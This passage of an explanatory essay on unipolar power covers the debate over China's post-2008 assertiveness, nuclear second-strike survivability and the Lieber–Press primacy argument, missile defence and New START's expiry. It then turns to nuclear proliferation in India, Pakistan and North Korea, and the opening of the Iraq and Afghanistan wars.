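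Even China's rare earth embargo against Japan in September 2010 is uncertain, though most accounts treat it as fact. It reportedly began on 21 September, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near islands that both countries claim. Johnston checked Japanese customs records for six categories of rare earths at four ports. An order from Beijing should have cut all these imports at the same time, but changes at one port had little relation to changes at another, and 17 percent of the figures rose from September to October. He concludes that if there was an embargo, it was "a very ragged one".

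Johnston's conclusion depends heavily on how he defines assertiveness. In *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014), Dingding Chen and Xiaoyu Pu welcomed his challenge to the common view but called the definition too narrow. A country can press its claims harder by sending more ships, without making verbal threats. Johnston also published in the spring of 2013, a few months before China began building its artificial islands.

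Johnston is more convincing about 2010, and Doshi about the decade that followed. It is harder to say how much of that later change the crisis caused. China's growth would have paid for a bigger navy anyway, and China had bought the hull of its first carrier in 1998 and was refitting it well before Lehman failed. Some of the friction at sea arose because a United Nations deadline in May 2009, unrelated to the crisis, prompted Vietnam and Malaysia to submit claims to the seabed, and China responded. Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, was a more forceful leader than Hu. The crisis probably persuaded some Chinese leaders that they could act sooner and at less risk, but it is unlikely to have given them new aims.

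### Acting on a belief in decline

Governments cannot observe power directly, so they act on estimates of it, and some of those actions make the estimates come true. A navy that orders ships because it expects its rival to weaken will have those ships even if the rival stays strong. Beliefs about a rival's intentions can also be self-fulfilling. Wachman (2011), in *China's Current and Emerging Foreign Policy Priorities*, told a congressional commission that calling China "more assertive" was a "risky distraction". Johnston feared that such talk would leave Americans fewer policies they could openly defend, much as the Chinese belief in American "containment" was doing in Beijing. Each country would then arm against what it took to be the other's new ambitions.

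The United States also acted on the belief. In 2010 the country's top military officer, Admiral Mike Mullen, called the national debt the most significant threat to American security. In August 2011 Congress capped federal spending for a decade, and the Pentagon cut about $487 billion from its planned spending. Three days after Obama signed the law, Standard & Poor's lowered the government's credit rating from the top grade for the first time. Investors responded by buying more American government bonds, and the interest rate on ten-year bonds fell below 2 percent the following month.

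## Why nuclear forces kept Russia and China beyond American control

In 1999 Russia's output at market exchange rates was about 2 percent of America's. The United States still could not have forced Russia to disarm, change its government or give up territory, because Russia had inherited thousands of nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union. China had far fewer, but enough to make an American president hesitate. Nuclear weapons limited American power throughout the years when the American lead was largest, and the financial crisis of 2008 did not change this.

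One state can coerce another by threatening it with more harm than it would suffer by giving in. NATO could do this to Serbia in 1999 because Serbia could not bomb American cities. Russia could, and the damage it could do depended little on the size of its economy. In the 1980s the physicist Frank von Hippel and two colleagues estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many Americans as possible, would promptly kill between 25 million and 66 million people. The strategist James Wirtz cites their figures in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters about American nuclear superiority. Nothing Washington wanted from Moscow after 1991 was worth even a small fraction of those deaths.

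The threat works only if the nuclear weapons can survive an enemy's first strike and still be used to strike back. Strategists call such weapons a second-strike force. A counterforce attack targets these weapons rather than cities.

### How nuclear weapons survive an attack

A missile submarine is the hardest target to destroy when it is at sea, because an attacker has to find it first, but one of the easiest when it is in port. It can carry sixteen or more missiles, most of them with several warheads.

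Missiles on trucks also survive by hiding and moving. A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. In that time, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If a warhead wrecks any truck within 4 kilometres, an attacker who knew exactly where the truck was at launch would still need about forty warheads to cover that area. Firing from a submarine close to the coast, with a flight time of 15 minutes, would reduce the number to about ten. Roads and terrain limit where a truck can go, but few attackers could spare that many warheads for each of dozens of trucks.

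Missiles in underground silos can't move, so protecting them from attack depends on concrete, on having many of them, or on launching them before the enemy's warheads land. Under the last approach, called launch on warning, a government fires its missiles when satellites or radars report an attack. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, describe how both superpowers came to depend on this in the 1970s and 1980s, although it left leaders only minutes to decide and a false alarm could have started a war. They think Russia lost the option in the 1990s, when the United States armed submarines with accurate Trident D-5 missiles that could reach Russian silos faster than Moscow could react. But the margin was between a few seconds and a few minutes, and no careful American planner would have relied on it.

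Surviving missiles are also useless if nobody can order them to fire. Blair (a former missile launch officer) and Chen think only a strike on Russia's leaders and communications could plausibly have prevented retaliation. But Russia has a backup system, Perimeter, whose rockets can broadcast launch orders to the silos if other links fail.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has 300 missiles in silos and an attacker fires two warheads at each, with a 90 percent chance that any one warhead destroys its target. A missile survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. On average three missiles survive. Each missile has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, so the chance that all 300 are destroyed is

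0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would destroy 99 percent of the missiles on average, but would still have a 95 percent chance of leaving at least one able to fire back. A third warhead on each silo would raise the chance of destroying every missile to 74 percent, but that would take 900 warheads and leave a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. Small forces are much more vulnerable, and two warheads per missile would have an 83 percent chance of destroying an entire force of 18.

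The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where every missile is, that none leaves before the warheads arrive, and that each warhead's success is independent of the others'. All three assumptions can fail. If ten missiles are on trucks that the attacker hasn't found, those ten survive however accurate his warheads are. If a guidance fault shared by every warhead lowers each one's chance of destroying its target to 70 percent, the average number of surviving missiles rises from three to 27. The attacker could not be sure of discovering such a fault without fighting the war.

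### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

Russia let its forces decay after 1991. Its missile submarines went on about 60 patrols in 1990 but about two a year after 2000, when all nine were in port most of the time. Its mobile missiles rarely left their bases, and its early-warning radars had a gap facing the Pacific. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States had meanwhile improved its own weapons so much that it was close to being able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike, an ability they called nuclear primacy.

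To test the idea, they built a computer model of a surprise attack on Russia in peacetime. They aimed the most accurate American warheads at the most hardened targets, and the fastest-arriving ones at the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, so that Moscow would have almost no warning. The simulated attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets and had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when they assumed that American weapons were 20 percent less accurate or only 70 percent reliable, or that Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

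China looked even weaker. Its 18 intercontinental missiles were all in fixed positions, unfuelled and with their warheads in storage. Fuelling them took about two hours. Lieber and Press thought an American strike on China could succeed even if Chinese forces were already on alert.

Critics challenged the assumptions about Russia. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought it "a stretch" to assume that no mobile missiles were ever on patrol. He also pointed out in *Open to question* (Podvig 2006) that the United States had cut its own bombers and missiles by half or more since the Cold War, so falling Russian numbers were weak evidence of decay. Blair and Chen had heard from people with access to intelligence that one or two regiments of mobile missiles, with nine missiles each, were usually in the field. They noted that arming the American bombers would take between 12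 and 72 hours and would be easy to detect. They estimated that between "a handful" and "tens" of Russian mobile weapons would survive.

Lieber and Press answered Podvig in the comments under *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (Podvig 2006), a longer version of his criticism. They had interviewed experts who believed the whole mobile force was sometimes in its garrisons, though they admitted there was little solid evidence either way. They agreed with him that an attack out of the blue was very unlikely and that Russia could make its forces safer in a crisis by dispersing them. In the longer version of their study they had written that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail".

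That concession matters more than the dispute over patrols. To coerce Russia, the United States would have had to say what it wanted and what would happen if Russia refused, and Russia would have responded to such a threat by sending its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles into the forest. Blair and Chen made this point. Wirtz argued more generally that the United States might have had the opportunity for a disarming strike in peacetime, when it had no motive, but would have lost that opportunity in a crisis that gave it a motive. Even if the model was right, Washington could have destroyed Russia's arsenal by surprise, killing millions of Russians, but could hardly have used that capability to give Russia orders.

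### How few weapons are enough

An alert would have helped China much less in 2006, so the argument about China depended on how much risk an American president would accept. Tom Sauer, another of the letter writers, thought that "one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon" was enough to deter, because no American interest was worth the certain loss of a major city. Chinese leaders had long seemed to agree. According to Blair and Chen, China deliberately kept a small force, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and planned to absorb an attack before hitting back.

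Lieber and Press replied that governments have often risked more than a city. Germany did in 1914 and 1939, and Britain did when it fought on alone in 1940. In the 1950s the United States planned to answer a Soviet invasion of Europe with an all-out nuclear attack, although its leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation. Lieber and Press also credited American superiority with forcing the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to back down over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and over Cuba in 1962.

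Their examples from the world wars are sobering, but those governments mostly did not expect the losses they suffered, whereas a government facing nuclear missiles knows what it is risking. The Cuban missile crisis is also mixed evidence. President Kennedy had an enormous nuclear advantage, yet he chose a blockade over an air strike and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement.

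The record after 1991 favours the sceptics. If Lieber and Press were right about the balance, the United States could have disarmed China at any time in the 1990s. Blair and Chen thought that, at least on paper, it could have disarmed Russia too for over a decade, and that neither side had taken much notice. Lantis observed that American nuclear superiority had not slowed China's military modernisation, or even stopped North Korea and Iran from pursuing weapons programmes.

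Analysts and officials also disagreed about whether Washington had sought nuclear primacy at all. As evidence that it had, Lieber and Press pointed to a new fuse that would let about a thousand more submarine warheads explode at ground level, which is useful mainly against silos. A Pentagon official called their reading "an erroneous inference", and Sauer blamed weapons laboratories and mid-level officials protecting their budgets. Blair and Chen found that American planners had for decades demanded the destruction of 70 to 90 percent of Soviet targets, and as late as 1991 aimed 69 warheads at a single radar near Moscow. This suggests that planners wanted to be able to destroy as much of the enemy's nuclear forces as they could, without believing that they could destroy them all.

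### Better sensors and accuracy

Lieber and Press extended their argument in 2017, focusing less on Russia's decay than on technology that would threaten any arsenal. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, attributes the change to better missile guidance and more precise submarine positioning. In the example of 300 silos with two warheads aimed at each, this improvement cuts the average number of surviving silos from 248 to three.

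Nuclear forces have also become harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and computers that can combine their data quickly enough to be useful. Lieber and Press add that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

Lieber and Press argue persuasively that missile silos are vulnerable. The case is less settled for missiles on trucks and submarines, because an attacker has to track all of them at once until its warheads arrive. The defender can use decoys, tunnels and jamming, and can keep its missiles close to home, where its other forces protect them. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 symposium paper, describes optimists about deterrence as thinking that even a vulnerable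 arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. Lieber and Press themselves expect powerful countries to be able to keep their forces safe, and poorer ones with small arsenals to struggle.

### Russia's recovery and China's buildup

Russia had the money to repair its forces once oil prices rose. It still has more than 300 intercontinental missiles, many of them on trucks, though some experts had expected it to have as few as 150 by 2010. It has also built eight submarines of the new Borei class. SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads available for military use, against 3,700 for the United States and 600 for China.

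China's nuclear forces changed more. In the mid-2000s China had roughly 80 to 130 warheads, most of which could not reach the United States. It then fielded mobile missiles with enough range to do so and began sending missile submarines on patrol. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found that it was building more than 300 silos in its northern deserts. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press 2023) predicted that China's deployed warheads would double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s in 2024. The stockpile had grown more slowly than the Pentagon expected, but the report still forecast more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

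An attacker has to hit every silo unless he knows which are empty. By late 2025 the Pentagon believed China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of its silos. Together with truck-mounted missiles and submarines, the silos have given China a far better second-strike force than it had in 2006, when Lieber and Press thought China was unlikely to have a survivable one within a decade.

They were right, however, that China would respond vigorously to its weakness. Sauer had predicted that neither Russia nor China would take significant countermeasures. China's motives are uncertain, and it waited about fifteen years before its largest expansion, and by then it was also much richer. But American improvements gave it a reason to build, and it is hard to see how Washington could have preserved its nuclear advantage over a country whose economy was growing that fast.

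### Missile defence

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. Each feared that missile defenses would tempt the other to strike first. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, saying that the country needed protection from states like North Korea, and the Pentagon began to install interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. It now has 44, and they have hit their targets in little more than half of tests.

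Lieber and Press acknowledged that such a system could not stop a full Russian attack, but they argued that it could be useful after an American first strike, when only a few enemy missiles remained. If each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of hitting and there were no decoys, the United States could fire 14 interceptors at each of three warheads and would almost certainly stop them all. Against 30 warheads, it could fire two at some and only one at the rest, and 11 or 12 would get through on average. A government that fears losing most of its arsenal in a first strike can therefore see the system as a threat, even though it would be nearly worthless against an intact arsenal.

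Russia and China have answered American missile defences with more missiles and with weapons designed to get around those defences. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled a manoeuvring glider launched by rocket, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

President Trump's Golden Dome, which he ordered in January 2025, is meant to shield the United States against Russia and China as well as smaller powers. Earlier governments had aimed their defences at small powers and relied on deterrence against large ones. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish the system before he left office. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch, before they could release warheads and decoys. But a satellite in low orbit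 passes over any one place for only a few minutes, so most of the interceptors would be elsewhere when an attack began. An opponent can add missiles in one place more cheaply than the United States can add satellites around the world. Golden Dome might complicate a small attack, but it would have to work far better than any existing defence to end American fear of a large one.

### The end of New START

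New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. From 2011 it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would keep to the main limits. Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

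New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to observe its limits for another year, and Trump had called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new treaty instead. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons, and also wanted to address China's buildup. China refused to join, saying that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

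China's silos help explain American reluctance. Aiming two warheads at each of some 320 silos would take 640 warheads, two-fifths of what New START allowed, and would leave Russia's forces intact. The United States could add stored warheads to its existing missiles, but Russia could do the same, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia might do it faster.

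By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A singleton could have set nuclear limits itself, but after thirty-five years as the strongest state, the United States could not get Russia and China to negotiate on its terms.

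### What nuclear weapons do not protect

The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear warheads when it fell apart, but they could not rescue its failing economy or stop republics from leaving. Russia could not use the warheads it inherited to keep Poland or the Baltic states out of NATO, or to stop NATO from bombing Serbia. China's arsenal did not keep American carriers away from Taiwan in 1996 or prevent the United States from cutting off China's supply of advanced chips in 2022.

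A nuclear threat is believable when a government's survival or its core territory is at stake, because it might then have little left to lose. The threat becomes less believable as the stakes fall, and no one expected Moscow to risk the destruction of Russia for Kosovo. The United States could therefore press both countries hard on matters they cared about but would not risk nuclear war over, and it often succeeded. Rivals that are confident of surviving also have less need to match American armies and fleets. *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro 2014) concludes that American military preponderance could last in a nuclear world, though it would probably bring frequent wars.

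The boundary is not fixed, though, and each side tries to move it. Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage Western help for Ukraine, which is not Russian territory. Taiwan is more dangerous, because China's government regards the island as part of China, while the United States sells it arms and might fight for it. In 2006 Lieber and Press thought American nuclear superiority could make Beijing more cautious there. China now has hundreds of warheads that can reach the United States, which gives it more reason to expect caution from Washington.

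## How India, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb despite American opposition

India, Pakistan and North Korea openly became nuclear powers between 1998 and 2006, when American predominance was near its height. The United States had spent years trying to stop all three, and most governments agreed with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 reserves nuclear weapons for states that had exploded one before 1967, and almost every other country has promised not to acquire them. India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed it but later withdrew.

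### How India hid its preparations

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. In response the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that restricts nuclear trade, and a few years later it stopped its own nuclear exports to India. India did not test again for 24 years, although it could have done so at any time.

In 1995, American satellites spotted Indian preparations for nuclear tests at Pokhran, a desert site southwest of Delhi, and American diplomats protested. The tests did not take place. Many observers credited the protest, according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), though the National Security Archive adds that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. But Indian officials learned from the protest what American analysts looked for in satellite pictures.

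In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, took office at the head of a coalition. An American envoy warned the new government against testing in April, and Indian leaders indicated that they would do nothing hasty. Even senior cabinet ministers did not know of the plan to test. Crews at Pokhran worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its old parking spots by dawn and hid the shafts under netting (Clark 2021).

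India announced three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. The news surprised American intelligence agencies, which had a combined budget of $26.7 billion that year. "We did not get it right. Period," said George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, investigated the failure for Tenet and found that American satellites took far more pictures than analysts could examine.

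Better warning of India's tests might not have helped. Pakistan was widely expected to test after India did, and President Clinton repeatedly telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to offer aid and fighter aircraft if Pakistan held back. Pakistan still announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth two days later.

### Sanctions that lasted six months

American law left Clinton little choice about how to respond. The Glenn Amendment of 1994 required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any new country that tested a bomb. He also had to bar American banks from lending to its government and oppose loans to it from the World Bank and the IMF. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* notes that no president had used the law before, and that it gave the president no power to waive or end the sanctions. A threat that the president cannot withdraw is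 easier to believe, but once India had tested, Clinton could not offer to lift the sanctions in return for restraint unless Congress changed the law.

The sanctions did much less economic damage than the sums at stake suggested. The White House's *Potential Scope of India Sanctions* (1998) listed up to $10.2 billion in investment insurance and financing, and $3.8 billion in upcoming loans from international lenders. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a model of world trade to estimate the cost to India at $320 million, less than a tenth of one percent of its output. It estimated the cost at $57 million for Pakistan and $161 million for the United States. India's government estimated its own loss at about $1.5 billion.

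A trade model leaves out the effects of frightened investors and of other governments joining the sanctions. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) tracks flows of money instead. Fourteen countries suspended aid, and Japan alone cancelled $1.2 billion in loans to India. In the three months from April 1998, India took in $4.2 billion less foreign capital than a year earlier, a drop equal to about 1 percent of its annual output. The Asian financial crisis and India's own economic policies caused some of this drop. India soon made up the loss by selling bonds to Indians living abroad.

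Pakistan was far more exposed because it depended on an IMF loan and had yet to receive $1.2 billion of it. The United States and its allies blocked the payments. Pakistan's foreign currency reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, and the government halved its growth forecast.

Sanctions could seriously hurt Pakistan, but Washington soon eased them. American wheat farmers wanted to bid for a Pakistani order of 365,000 tons, so the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits, and Clinton signed the exemption the day before bidding closed. The administration also did not want a newly nuclear country to go bankrupt. In October Congress let Clinton waive most of the other sanctions, and he had done so by December.

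Morrow and Carriere thought this was too soon to show whether sanctions could have changed Indian or Pakistani policy. They also suggested that the threat of sanctions might have delayed the tests by many years. Washington's demands included an end to testing, and neither country has tested since. But both refused to sign the test ban treaty and kept building weapons. SIPRI estimated that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2025.

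President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, because he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban. Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* quotes the State Department's spokesman as saying, "We intend to support those who support us." India's finance minister said the sanctions "had no meaning" for his country's economy, apart from some defence supplies. Washington had also overlooked Pakistan's nuclear work in the 1980s, while the two countries armed the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union. It cut off aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left.

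Sanctions strong enough to disarm India or Pakistan would have had to last for years and include every rich economy. They might still have failed, since India feared China and Pakistan feared India. Brookings' *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy* treated disarmament of the two countries as conceivable only alongside great progress towards worldwide nuclear disarmament and much better relations between India and its two rivals. The United States would have had to give up much of its own arsenal, or guarantee Pakistan's security against India and India's against China, and it was not willing to do either for the sake of South Asia.

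### The exception for India

By 2005 Washington wanted India as a partner, largely to offset China. That July Bush promised to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the NPT. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* traces the steps. Congress changed the law in 2006, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its rules at the Bush administration's request. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, and it took effect that December.

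The agreement required India to open its civilian reactors to international inspectors but let India keep its weapons and the plants that supplied them. Bush's critics objected that he was rewarding a country for waiting out its punishment. His defenders answered that India would never disarm, so Washington might as well gain a friend. They were probably right about India, but the agreement made it harder to tell other countries that the rules applied to everyone.

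American companies gained little from it at first. A 2010 Indian law deterred them because it meant a reactor's supplier could be liable for an accident. India has since changed its liability rules and opened nuclear power to private firms, and in August 2026 American companies were preparing comments on the draft regulations, according to The New Indian Express's *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026).

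The United States still treats friends and enemies differently. In July 2026 it announced a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that covers uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. At the time, it was fighting a war with Iran that had begun largely over Iran's nuclear programme (Hindustan Times, *US formally announces landmark civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

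### North Korea and the strike that Clinton rejected

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In May 1994 North Korea began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Chemists could extract enough plutonium from them for five or six bombs.

The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. Defense Secretary William Perry was confident that the attack would work without spreading much radiation. But he expected North Korea to respond by invading the South. Seoul, with more than ten million people, lies within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that the first three months of a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers, not counting civilians. North Korea could therefore deter the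 United States before it had a usable nuclear weapon.

Clinton was considering reinforcements when former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and got Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, to agree to a freeze. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would shut down its reactor and plutonium plant under inspection. In return, an American-led group would supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and build two modern reactors that were harder to use for making bombs. Both countries also promised to move towards normal relations.

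The plutonium freeze held for eight years and cost the United States about $400 million, mostly for oil, while South Korea and Japan paid for most of the reactor work. North Korea also stopped building two bigger reactors that could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the concrete for the first new reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile North Korea was secretly buying equipment for enriching uranium, partly from A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme. Khan also sold to Iran and Libya, so the failure to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb made it harder to stop all three countries.

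American officials confronted North Korea about the uranium programme in October 2002. In November the United States and its partners suspended oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January and began extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods. It had cheated, and Bush had reason to be angry. But the uranium programme was probably years from producing a bomb, whereas the plutonium was ready to use. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, later argued persuasively that Washington had made a grave mistake in letting the freeze collapse.

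North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. The explosion was less than a tenth as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. The country's sixth test, in September 2017, was at least several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That year it also tested three missiles of intercontinental range, and the last, fired in November, could probably reach Washington with a light enough warhead. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", then met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, three times without getting an agreement to disarm. SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

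After 2006 Washington relied mainly on sanctions, which needed China's cooperation because China accounted for most of North Korea's trade. In 2017 China voted for the harshest UN sanctions up to that point, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than four-fifths the next year. But China kept supplying oil and food because it feared a collapse on its border, and possibly American troops there, more than it feared North Korea's bomb. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

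Force would probably have stopped North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994, but it would have meant a major war. Keeping the Agreed Framework alive would have been much less damaging, though Washington would have had to pay and eventually recognise a brutal government that was breaking part of the agreement, and it might only have slowed the programme.

### The countries that gave up

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, and Ukraine alone had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and all three countries needed money and recognition. Washington paid to dismantle missiles and silos, and Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations. In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised in Budapest to respect the three countries' borders. By the end of 1996 all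 the warheads were in Russia. This was Washington's greatest success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, though it came with Moscow's help. Russia broke the Budapest promise when it seized Crimea in 2014.

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk had its six bombs taken apart around 1990 and announced this in 1993. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and his government was preparing to give up white rule. These changes influenced the decision more than American pressure did.

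Iraq gave up its secret nuclear programme because it lost the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors then found and dismantled the programme, which might have produced a bomb within a few years. Monteiro notes that Saddam Hussein abandoned it grudgingly, when sanctions made it impossible to buy what he needed. Coercion worked on Iraq, but it took half a million American troops and then years of sanctions that impoverished ordinary Iraqis. Even then, the United States was so unsure of the result that it invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed.

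Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. He had wanted to escape sanctions for years, and he opened secret talks with Britain and the United States as the invasion of Iraq began. In October 2003 the two countries had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Gaddafi gave up little, since many of his centrifuges were still in crates. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 deal "an invasion tactic".

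### Whether American power spreads the bomb or limits it

Monteiro argues that a world with one superpower gives its weaker enemies unusually strong reasons to want nuclear weapons. They can't be sure what the superpower will do next, and their armies are too weak to deter an attack. During the Cold War they could ask the other superpower for protection. After the Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, lamented, "We don't have a patron anymore." A state without a patron has to protect itself, and nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike do that better than anything else it can afford.

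The superpower has equally good reasons to object, because it can hardly coerce or overthrow a government that has the bomb. It therefore demands that the weaker state stop its nuclear program. If that state gives in, it is certain to stay vulnerable, so it may prefer to risk a war. Any such war then frightens other weak states into speeding up their own programs. Monteiro's best example is North Korea, whose officials told American diplomats about two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003 that they had nuclear weapons.

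The timing does not fully fit that explanation. North Korea had started its Yongbyon reactor in 1986, when the Soviet Union was still its patron, and it left the NPT before the invasion of Iraq. India and Pakistan armed mainly against their neighbours. Wohlforth (2012), reviewing Monteiro's article, added that reliable protectors are hard to find in any international system. China, for example, built its bomb after falling out with Moscow.

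The small number of new nuclear states also counts against Monteiro's argument, at least as a forecast of how many there would be. Eight countries followed the United States in building a bomb between 1949 and 1990, counting Pakistan, which could assemble one by 1990. Since 1991 only North Korea has joined them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine.

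American pressure helped considerably to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In the 1970s Washington made South Korea and Taiwan abandon weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw its support. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions look useless because people judge them by the countries that defied them and overlook those that the threat deterred from ever starting a programme. Morrow and Carriere wrote in 1999 that the Glenn Amendment was irrelevant to states like North Korea that were already cut off from the world economy. American pressure therefore works best on countries that trade with the United States or rely on its protection, and worst on the enemies Monteiro describes.

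Both arguments can be right, because American power frightens some countries and protects others. Monteiro himself accepts that an American withdrawal from a region would increase the pressure there to build bombs. He quotes another political scientist, Robert Lieber, who expected that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would then have strong motives to do so. South Korea faces the North's arsenal, and Trump has questioned the cost of defending the South. In polls in recent years, about seven in ten South Koreans have said they want their country to have its own bomb.

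## Iraq and Afghanistan: military victory without political control

The United States overthrew the Taliban government of Afghanistan in about two months in 2001 and Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq in three weeks in 2003. Unlike North Korea in 1994, neither government could threaten enough harm to keep American troops out. Washington then spent most of two decades trying to settle who would govern the two countries. The Taliban rule Afghanistan again, and in 2026 Iraqi militias paid by the Iraqi government fought on Iran's side against the United States.

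### Two quick invasions

Al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks of September 2001, was based in Afghanistan, and the Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. The United States began bombing on 7 October. On the ground it relied on a few hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers, who called in air strikes for Afghan militias already at war with the Taliban. Kabul fell on 13 November and Kandahar, the Taliban's home city, in early December.

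The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003 with about 175,000 troops, some 130,000 of them American and most of the rest British. They took Baghdad on 9 April. President Bush wanted to remove weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist, and to replace Saddam Hussein with a friendly democracy.

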